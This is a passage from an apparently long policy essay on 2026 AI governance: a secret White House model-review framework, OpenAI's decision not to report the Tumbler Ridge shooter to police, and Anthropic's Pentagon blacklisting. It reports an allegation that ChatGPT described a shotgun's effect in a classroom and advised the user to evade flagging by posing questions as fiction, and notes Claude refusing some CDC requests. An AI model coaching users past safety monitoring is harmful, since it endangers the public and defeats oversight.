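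OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the limited release on 26 June. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, about 20 organisations got access, and OpenAI did not name them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described sending names to the government and receiving feedback. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because the process kept the best tools from people defending computer systems, among others. The general release followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

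The government delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days, three weeks after the president signed an order disclaiming any power to require preclearance. According to Axios's source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant agencies had "tested and approved" the model.

Similarly, on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over access for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The company had drawn up the list of users itself in April, but by July it needed the government's agreement to add to it.

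### The secret framework

The agencies finished their framework at the beginning of August, about when the 60 days ran out. The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself, so people outside government expected to read it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

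On 4 August officials went through the document with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. Politico reported that they wanted to keep running A/B tests, in which a developer compares versions of a model, without government interference, according to a summary in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

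*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the policy exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who spoke to Politico. Those models are less capable than the best American ones, which is a reason to test other models first. But a test before release matters more for an open-weight model, since its developer loses control of it afterwards. In Anthropic's tests, the models that matched Fable's exploit code included Kimi K2.7, from a series whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, publishes the weights. If Anthropic is right, the government suspended Fable for something that people could also do with an exempt model they run themselves.

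Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition of left and right calling for the secret framework to be published, and noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A small company cannot easily plan around rules that only its biggest competitors have read. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that federal agencies were sued in early September amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption.

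Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes the best argument against the framework's secrecy. An outside test is meant to give people a second opinion on a developer's claims, which a secret test cannot do. Outsiders may suspect favouritism if the government clears a model, or a grudge if it holds one back, as with Fable. The article accepts that officials should hide details that would help attackers, but argues that they have no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

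The definition is harder to publish than the article suggests, because a precise threshold for hacking ability would also show attackers which models to steal. There is much less reason to hide who chooses the trusted partners, how long a review takes or how a developer can dispute the result.

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework of August 2026 | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company promises** | Access to models before and after release, on unpublished terms | Up to 30 days' access to models above a secret threshold | To limit a dangerous model to chosen defenders |
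| **Can an outsider check?** | No, except where CAISI or the company publishes a result | No | Partly, since the public can see whether a model is on sale |
| **Who checks** | CAISI, with other agencies | The NSA decides which models count; agencies review them | Anthropic |
| **What follows a breach** | Nothing public | No penalty in the order, but the government has other powers | Criticism |
| **Who can leave** | Any company, as far as anyone outside knows | Any company, in law | Anthropic, at any time, until the government stepped in |

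### Models that have gone through it

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case. At the beginning of September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Astra is OpenAI's first model rated Critical for cyberattacks, so it is the kind of model the order was written for. Altman did not describe any changes that resulted from the review.

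Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI described this as its own choice and did not credit government testers, though they may have influenced the decision.

Nobody can compile a full list of these reviews. CBS reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even say whether it took place. Outsiders therefore could not tell a developer that quietly skipped the process from one that passed.

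### How voluntary is it?

Altman said the review of Astra was not mandatory, adding, "But we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Companies have reason to agree to such reviews because the federal government buys AI models, can prosecute or sue their makers, and showed in June that it can take a product off the market in an evening. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a lawyers' analysis, suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

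The economists' formula for voluntary agreements also applies here, with the threat of a recall in place of the threat of a law. Suppose 30 days of government access costs a developer $100 million in delayed sales, and a recall order like the one against Fable would cost it $1 billion. If the developer thinks cooperation lowers the chance of such an order from 20% to 5%, cooperating saves it an expected $150 million. That is more than the $100 million cost of access, so the developer will cooperate even if it thinks the tests are useless.

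Pressure of this kind can be good for safety. INPO's advice had more effect after the NRC shut the Peach Bottom reactors. But the NRC works from published rules and gives public reasons for its orders, and utilities can challenge them. An AI developer that wants to stay out of trouble has to guess what officials want, and they may want more than safety. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing early users could lead to "potential weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and the company had sued.

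No public evidence shows that politics caused the Fable order. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, faced a delay two weeks later over a model of similar ability, which is some evidence against a political motive. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after its own. Without published criteria, nobody can say whether the models or the companies' relationships with the administration explain the difference.

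Defenders reply that the government has little choice but to cooperate. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the companies know much more about AI safety than the government does. No one can yet certify a model as safe, so early access is useful because it gives the government advance knowledge of what is coming, including new ways to attack and defend computers, which it would want to keep private anyway. Agreements are also quicker to make and change than laws. CAISI could sign one and later renegotiate it, whereas a law that listed specific tests in 2024 would have missed much of what Mythos could do.

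This is a good reason to involve the companies and to keep the tests flexible. It is a weaker reason for leaving the process without a legal basis, because a statute can give an agency the power to test and let its staff choose the tests. TSA ended up with roughly that arrangement for pipelines.

The companies that cooperate most have asked for a statute. OpenAI wants Congress to make testing compulsory but leave the final decision on release to the developer. Anthropic goes further, and in its June statement supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after he testified in 2023, and that it had not done so partly because the technology was changing too fast.

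## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the duty to warn police

A company that sells access to an AI model sees what users type into it, and may learn of a threat before the police do. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada for "furtherance of violent activities" but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge.

### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI has confirmed the basic facts. Its automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a town of about 2,700 people. Human reviewers looked at the account, and the company considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Its test for a referral was whether a case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about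 school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). OpenAI decided that this case did not meet the test and closed the account.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She wounded 27 other people, according to the B.C. government (2026). OpenAI says it discovered her second account only after her name became public.

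OpenAI and the victims' families disagree about how the company decided in 2025 not to alert police. About a dozen employees discussed the shooter's account, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Some thought the chats pointed to real violence and urged managers to tell the Canadian authorities. The families allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

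The magazine Mother Jones has published what it says are parts of the chats, which Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* summarises. On the banned account, Van Rootselaar had discussed an attack on a famous shopping mall. On the second, ChatGPT reportedly described what a shotgun would do in a crowded classroom and advised her to avoid being flagged by presenting her questions as fiction. OpenAI says that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the logs on 3 December 2026, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons, so the public should soon be able to check these claims.

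The risk took eight months to come true, so it was probably not imminent in June 2025. OpenAI may therefore have applied its rule correctly. If so, the fault was in the rule, which did not cover serious dangers with no known date.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved anyone. Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily taken guns away, so one more report might have changed nothing. But the officers who knew about the guns never saw the chats, and they were best placed to judge what the chats meant.

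### What OpenAI promised Canada

Canadian ministers called OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. On 26 February O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, sent the AI minister, Evan Solomon, a letter with four commitments. OpenAI would work with Canadian officials and experts on its criteria for referrals, set up direct contact with Canadian police, point people in distress to local help, and get better at catching banned users who return.

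O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would report the June account if it found the account today. Its revised criteria account for dangerous users who may never state a target, a method and a time. She wrote that OpenAI worked on the criteria "several months ago", before the shooting, so it seems to have changed its rule without applying it to people it had already banned. In March Sam Altman agreed to review those old cases, according to Global News.

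In April, Altman published a letter to the town saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from the same month, explains the procedure. Software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context, and a small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, where mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The company still tells police only about an "imminent and credible" risk, so its decisions depend heavily on how flexibly staff interpret those words.

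Ministers have been cautious about how well OpenAI has kept its promises. In September 2026 Solomon's office confirmed that OpenAI was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases, but said it would be "premature" to call the measures sufficient. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, is supposed to assess them independently. On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). On 30 April he said it was still working out exactly what it would get. Its review was still going on in late September.

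OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. The total doesn't show whether 180 of the 200 people were dangerous, which would mean the system works well, or only 20, which would mean police investigated 180 innocent people. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including figures that would show how many of the people it referred were dangerous.

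| | OpenAI's rule in June 2025 | OpenAI's commitments since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the company undertakes** | To refer imminent and credible threats | To apply the same test more flexibly, keep in contact with the RCMP, catch returning users and publish reports |
| **Can an outsider check?** | No | The RCMP can see the referrals it receives, but not the cases OpenAI holds back |
| **Who checks** | OpenAI | OpenAI, with a review by the Canadian institute under way |
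| **What follows a breach** | Nothing | Political pressure, and damages if the courts find a legal duty |
| **Who can leave** | OpenAI could change the rule at any time | The same |

### Tarasoff and the special relationship

The common law imposes no general duty to rescue people or to warn them of danger. In the United States, someone who learns that another person is dangerous usually has no legal duty to tell anyone. The main exception arose from a 1969 killing in California.

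Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by the standards of the profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court let the claim by the victim's family go ahead even though the psychologist had called the police.

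The court relied on the "special relationship" between therapist and patient. California judges now first ask whether the defendant had a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. If so, they ask whether there are good reasons not to impose a duty, considering how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how heavy the burden would be. In a 2018 case about a stabbing at a university, the California Supreme Court said that in a typical special relationship, one side depends on the other, which has some control, and the duty extends to a limited group of people rather than the whole public.

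A chatbot company has some of these features. People confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist, and OpenAI has a word-for-word record of what they say, which most therapists do not. It can refuse a request or close an account. In this case, its staff had read the chats and thought them serious enough for a ban. A referral would also have taken little effort. British Columbia argues that OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) notes that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public.

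The case against a duty to warn rests partly on the differences between AI companies and therapists. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told TechCentral.ie that therapists are licensed, trained to assess threats and held to strict legal standards, whereas AI companies lack that expertise and accountability. Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado said that, under current law, a chatbot does not have a therapist's special relationship with its user. Scale is another difference. A therapist may have 50 patients, while O'Leary wrote that OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people.

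The families would have difficulties even if a judge treated OpenAI like a therapist. California's courts and legislature have narrowed Tarasoff, so a therapist is generally liable only if the patient made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Visitors to a famous mall probably do not count as identifiable victims, and the banned account is not known to have named anyone in Tumbler Ridge. But OpenAI cannot easily claim the protection the legislature gave to psychotherapists while insisting that it is not a psychotherapist.

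### The lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school followed on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit on 21 September. The number of lawsuits had reached 41 by November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026).

British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response, health care and a replacement school. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that before suing tobacco and opioid companies for public costs, the province passed a law for that purpose. This time it relies on California's common law, beginning with Tarasoff. The province's eight claims match the first eight in one of the families' suits.

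Several of these claims would not require a court to extend Tarasoff. One is negligent entrustment, the rule that can make a person liable for lending a car to a drunk driver. The province argues that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had banned for violent misuse. Another concerns ChatGPT's design, including its tendency to agree with troubled users. The fifth, negligent undertaking, would test whether a voluntary promise can create a legal duty. The province says that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect threats and refer them, and then did so carelessly. The province may again have trouble proving that anyone relied on the promise.

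California's SB 53 already gives companies a reason to promise less, and a win on that claim would give them another. Extending Tarasoff could also tempt them to review fewer suspicious chats, because they might have to report what they found.

In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suits, arguing that it is not a licensed psychotherapist, that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, and that ChatGPT is a "dynamic" online service, not a product. It made the same argument about warnings in a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

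OpenAI also wants courts in British Columbia to hear the Tumbler Ridge cases, because the witnesses are there and the case concerns local policing, mental health care and gun law. The province's attorney general replied that "the decision not to report happened in California". Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* notes that a Canadian court would probably award much less. It might also have less precedent for a duty to warn, since Canada's best-known ruling on the subject, from 1999, allowed a psychiatrist to break confidentiality to prevent serious violence but did not require it. Corley is due to hear OpenAI's request on 17 December.

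### A hundred plotters among 100 million users

The families allege that OpenAI kept quiet partly because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". That would be a poor excuse for ignoring a case its own staff had singled out. But the difficulty is real, because attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector would flag mostly innocent people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. The company's software flags 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which comes to 90 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. If the company reported every flagged user, the police would have to investigate more than 1,100 people to find each plotter.

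Human review changes the result a great deal. Suppose the first reviewers pass on 80% of the real plotters and 1% of the false alarms, and that investigators then refer 90% of the remaining plotters and 5% of the remaining innocent people:

| Stage | Plotters | Innocent people | Chance that one of them is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
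| Passed on by reviewers | 72 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 |
| Referred to police | 65 | 50 | More than 1 in 2 |

The police now receive 115 names, most of them worth having. At 15 minutes a case, the first review would take about 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 people working for a year, which a large AI company can afford. However, 35 plotters are not reported, because the software misses ten and reviewers dismiss the other 25.

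Reviewers can do worse than this. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told TechCentral.ie that current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist working out a murder from someone planning one, and that a credible threat shows only in patterns across several sessions. Reviewers read the same text as the software, so they may make the same mistakes. If they passed on 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, the police would receive the names of 500 innocent people along with those of the 65 plotters.

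People also dismiss correct warnings from software. In a separate California lawsuit, a woman alleges that OpenAI's software closed her ex-boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that an employee restored it the next day. The man had been stalking her, and police arrested him months later on charges including bomb threats. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reprints the complaint.

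A false alarm can do serious harm, especially if armed officers turn up at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI says it weighs the distress a referral could cause, along with users' privacy, before it calls the police. One of its referrals led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, which could make the conversation look quite different.

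Chinmayi Sharma warned that monitoring software could flag minority groups more often because of bias in its training data. If the software in the example wrongly flagged one group of 10 million users at twice the rate of other users, that group would make up 10% of users but account for 18% of the false alarms.

Monitoring may also drive away people who would have been safer talking. One of the judges who dissented in Tarasoff predicted in 1976 that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that violence would increase. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states as they adopted duty-to-warn laws, and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. Homicide rates change for many reasons, and talking to a chatbot is not therapy, so the figure may not carry over to ChatGPT, but it is evidence against assuming that more warnings always save lives. Real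 plotters can also learn to disguise their plans as fiction. If half of those the software would have caught did so, it would flag 45 plotters and still flag 100,000 innocent people.

These objections are strong against automatic reporting but much weaker against reporting the June 2025 account. By the time OpenAI's managers decided whether to report it, software and several employees had flagged it, and the company was sure enough to ban it. A ban needs less certainty than a call to the police, since losing access to a chatbot is a small harm. But a ban protects the public less than it seems to, because the user can open another account or switch to another company's chatbot.

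### Putting the threshold in law

British Columbia's government has asked Ottawa for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for when all AI companies must call the police. The province's attorney general has also asked for Criminal Code changes that would make people and companies accountable for what AI does. Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill University, criticised Ottawa's approach in The Logic, saying that regulation should "ensure compliance, not ... incentivize it".

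The federal government has moved more slowly. Its justice minister threatened legislation in February, but in April Solomon warned that "hard cases make bad laws" and wanted to see OpenAI's information first, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. At that point ministers had not decided whether a planned online harms bill would cover chatbots.

American law already requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 300 times the rate of its referrals over violence. These reports are easier to get right than reports of threats, because the material is itself illegal and software can often match it to known files, while assessing a threat requires judging what the writer intends to do.

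The closest model for a duty to report threats is the EU's Digital Services Act. Since 2024 it has required companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of something that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The danger does not have to be imminent, so the rule might have applied to the June account, but it is unsettled whether it covers private conversations with a chatbot.

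Penalties would affect the balance as much as the wording. If a law punished companies for every plotter they failed to report but never for reporting an innocent person, the company in the invented example would do best to skip its detailed investigation and refer everyone its first reviewers passed on. Police would then receive reports on seven more plotters and 950 more innocent people. A better rule would require a company to have a competent review process and to keep records of the cases it decided not to refer, which an inspector could sample. Some people quoted by TechCentral.ie want an independent body to assess the threats, rather than leaving the decision to a company worried about its reputation.

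## Anthropic and the Pentagon: may a company refuse the state?

In February 2026, Canadian ministers complained that an AI company had done too little to help the state. The same month, the American government fell out with another AI company, Anthropic, over the use of its model Claude. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not accept two uses, and the department shut the company out of defence contracts.

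Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the disagreement in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic held that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon held that it must decide for itself what its AI tools can safely do.

### The two uses

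American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The best account of what followed is Judge Lin's final ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

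Anthropic's military customers had promised to respect the two limits, which put the company in the same position as the outsiders in the other cases, who struggled to check what companies had promised. Anthropic cannot see what these customers ask Claude, and it cannot alter or switch off a model after the department has installed it.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. Anthropic was judging the limits of its own product, as an aircraft maker does when it sets a maximum speed.

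Anthropic's argument about surveillance was more political. The company said that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy millions of phone location records. Its staff could never read them all, but a model could use them to compile a file on every person in a city. A company that objects to this is objecting to the law as it stands, which it has no more authority to change than a citizen does.

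The department's main reason was that military decisions belong to the government. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also feared delay. He said the company's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception, and that an officer defending a base against a swarm of drones could not wait for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the two limits.

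The department also said it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, promising to avoid both would have hardly restricted it in practice. It objected mostly to a supplier setting the limits.

### From deadline to blacklist

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

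Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

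The formal supply-chain risk designations followed on 3 March, under two separate laws. A supply-chain risk here is the danger that someone in the supply chain will tamper with a product the government relies on. Gantt (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that officials had previously reserved the label for foreign firms such as Huawei.

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic filed in court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January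 (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

The two sides were still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". Mowshowitz reprints the message in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. The only change Michael still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in the clause on bulk data collection. Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

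### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post and accepted use for all lawful purposes. Sam Altman said the agreement also reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

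Altman told OpenAI's staff that operational decisions were not theirs to make. They might approve of a strike or disapprove of an invasion, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", he said, according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. Google also signed a contract, despite a protest letter from 600 employees. Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that the contract's wording is so loose that the Pentagon can do whatever it wants. Some OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic in court in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

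The two kinds of contract differ less in how anyone can check them than in what they promise:

| | Anthropic's terms | "All lawful uses" |
|---|---|---|
| **What the department promises** | To obey the law and avoid two named uses | To obey the law |
| **Can an outsider check?** | Barely, since Anthropic cannot see the prompts | Barely, for the same reason |
| **Who checks** | The department | The department, with Congress and the courts if a problem reaches them |
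| **What follows a breach** | Anthropic could sue or stop supplying new models | Whatever the law provides |
| **Who can leave** | Either side, though Anthropic's refusal to change its terms led to a ban | Either side, though a supplier that later objects might face the same ban |

### Powers to compel

American companies are generally free to turn down defence work. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage lapse after thousands of employees protested, and the government did not punish it. But Congress has given the president ways to override a refusal.

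The government's broadest power to compel companies comes from the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. The president can require a company to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Other parts of the Act let the government lend money to expand production and require companies to provide information. President Biden relied on the information powers in 2023 when he required AI developers to report their safety tests. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of priority orders a year, most of them routine. In 2020, President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators.

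The Act does not clearly fit Anthropic's case. Its regulations normally let a company reject a priority order if the customer will not accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms. The government could have replied that it wanted the same Claude it already had, without those limits. The Commerce Department can also direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject. An order to retrain Claude to perform tasks it now refuses would have been harder to defend, because that is closer to demanding a new product.

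Hegseth threatened to use the Act but chose the designations instead. Lin thought the threat undermined the designations, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and not a danger to it. The two ideas are not quite contradictory, because a supplier's reliability matters most when the supplier is essential. But the remedies are opposite, since the Act would have kept Claude in the department's systems and the designations removed it.

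Other powers are narrower. Surveillance laws require phone and internet companies to help with lawful wiretaps. In 2016 the FBI used a 1789 statute to obtain a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided how far that power goes. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June, can take a product away from its users but cannot make a company provide one.

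### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August.

The designation Lin reviewed rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin found that Anthropic was not an adversary. By then the government had stopped defending its claim that the company could access a model in use. It relied instead on the concern that a future version might contain hidden changes, and on a loss of trust. Lin answered that the department tests each version before installing it and had not explained why testing would miss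 such changes.

She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth condemned the company's "rhetoric" and "arrogance" in his post, and Michael listed its behaviour in the press among the reasons the risk had grown in his memorandum. Earlier, while the same limits were in force, the department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and had only praised it. Anthropic should also have had a chance to answer before the government barred it.

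Lin also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Section 3252 lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, but that power does not extend to stopping a company that makes army boots from using Claude in its accounts department. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit reviewed the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, when the United States was fighting Iran, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to MeriTalk, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the department obtains AI during a war.

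On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude as manipulation because it makes the model decline some tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", ETV Bharat reported, but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, regardless of its motives.

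Katsas gave little weight to the fact that Anthropic cannot alter an installed model, since the department will soon need the next version and Anthropic will train that one too. At the hearing in May, he had said that AI would be "totally different" three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

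The majority had some evidence for this fear. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency was using the commercial version, which has more safeguards than the military one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether the secretary's judgement was reasonable, not whether the fear was correct, and that it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

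Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". (A sign that bans knives, guns and other items from a courtroom does not ban sandwiches.) On her reading, the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

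Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with the dissent, objecting that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words described a narrower threat. But the majority's reading also has textual support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where § 3252 has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where § 3252 has "subvert", and judges usually assume that such changes in wording change the meaning.

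### How both rulings can stand

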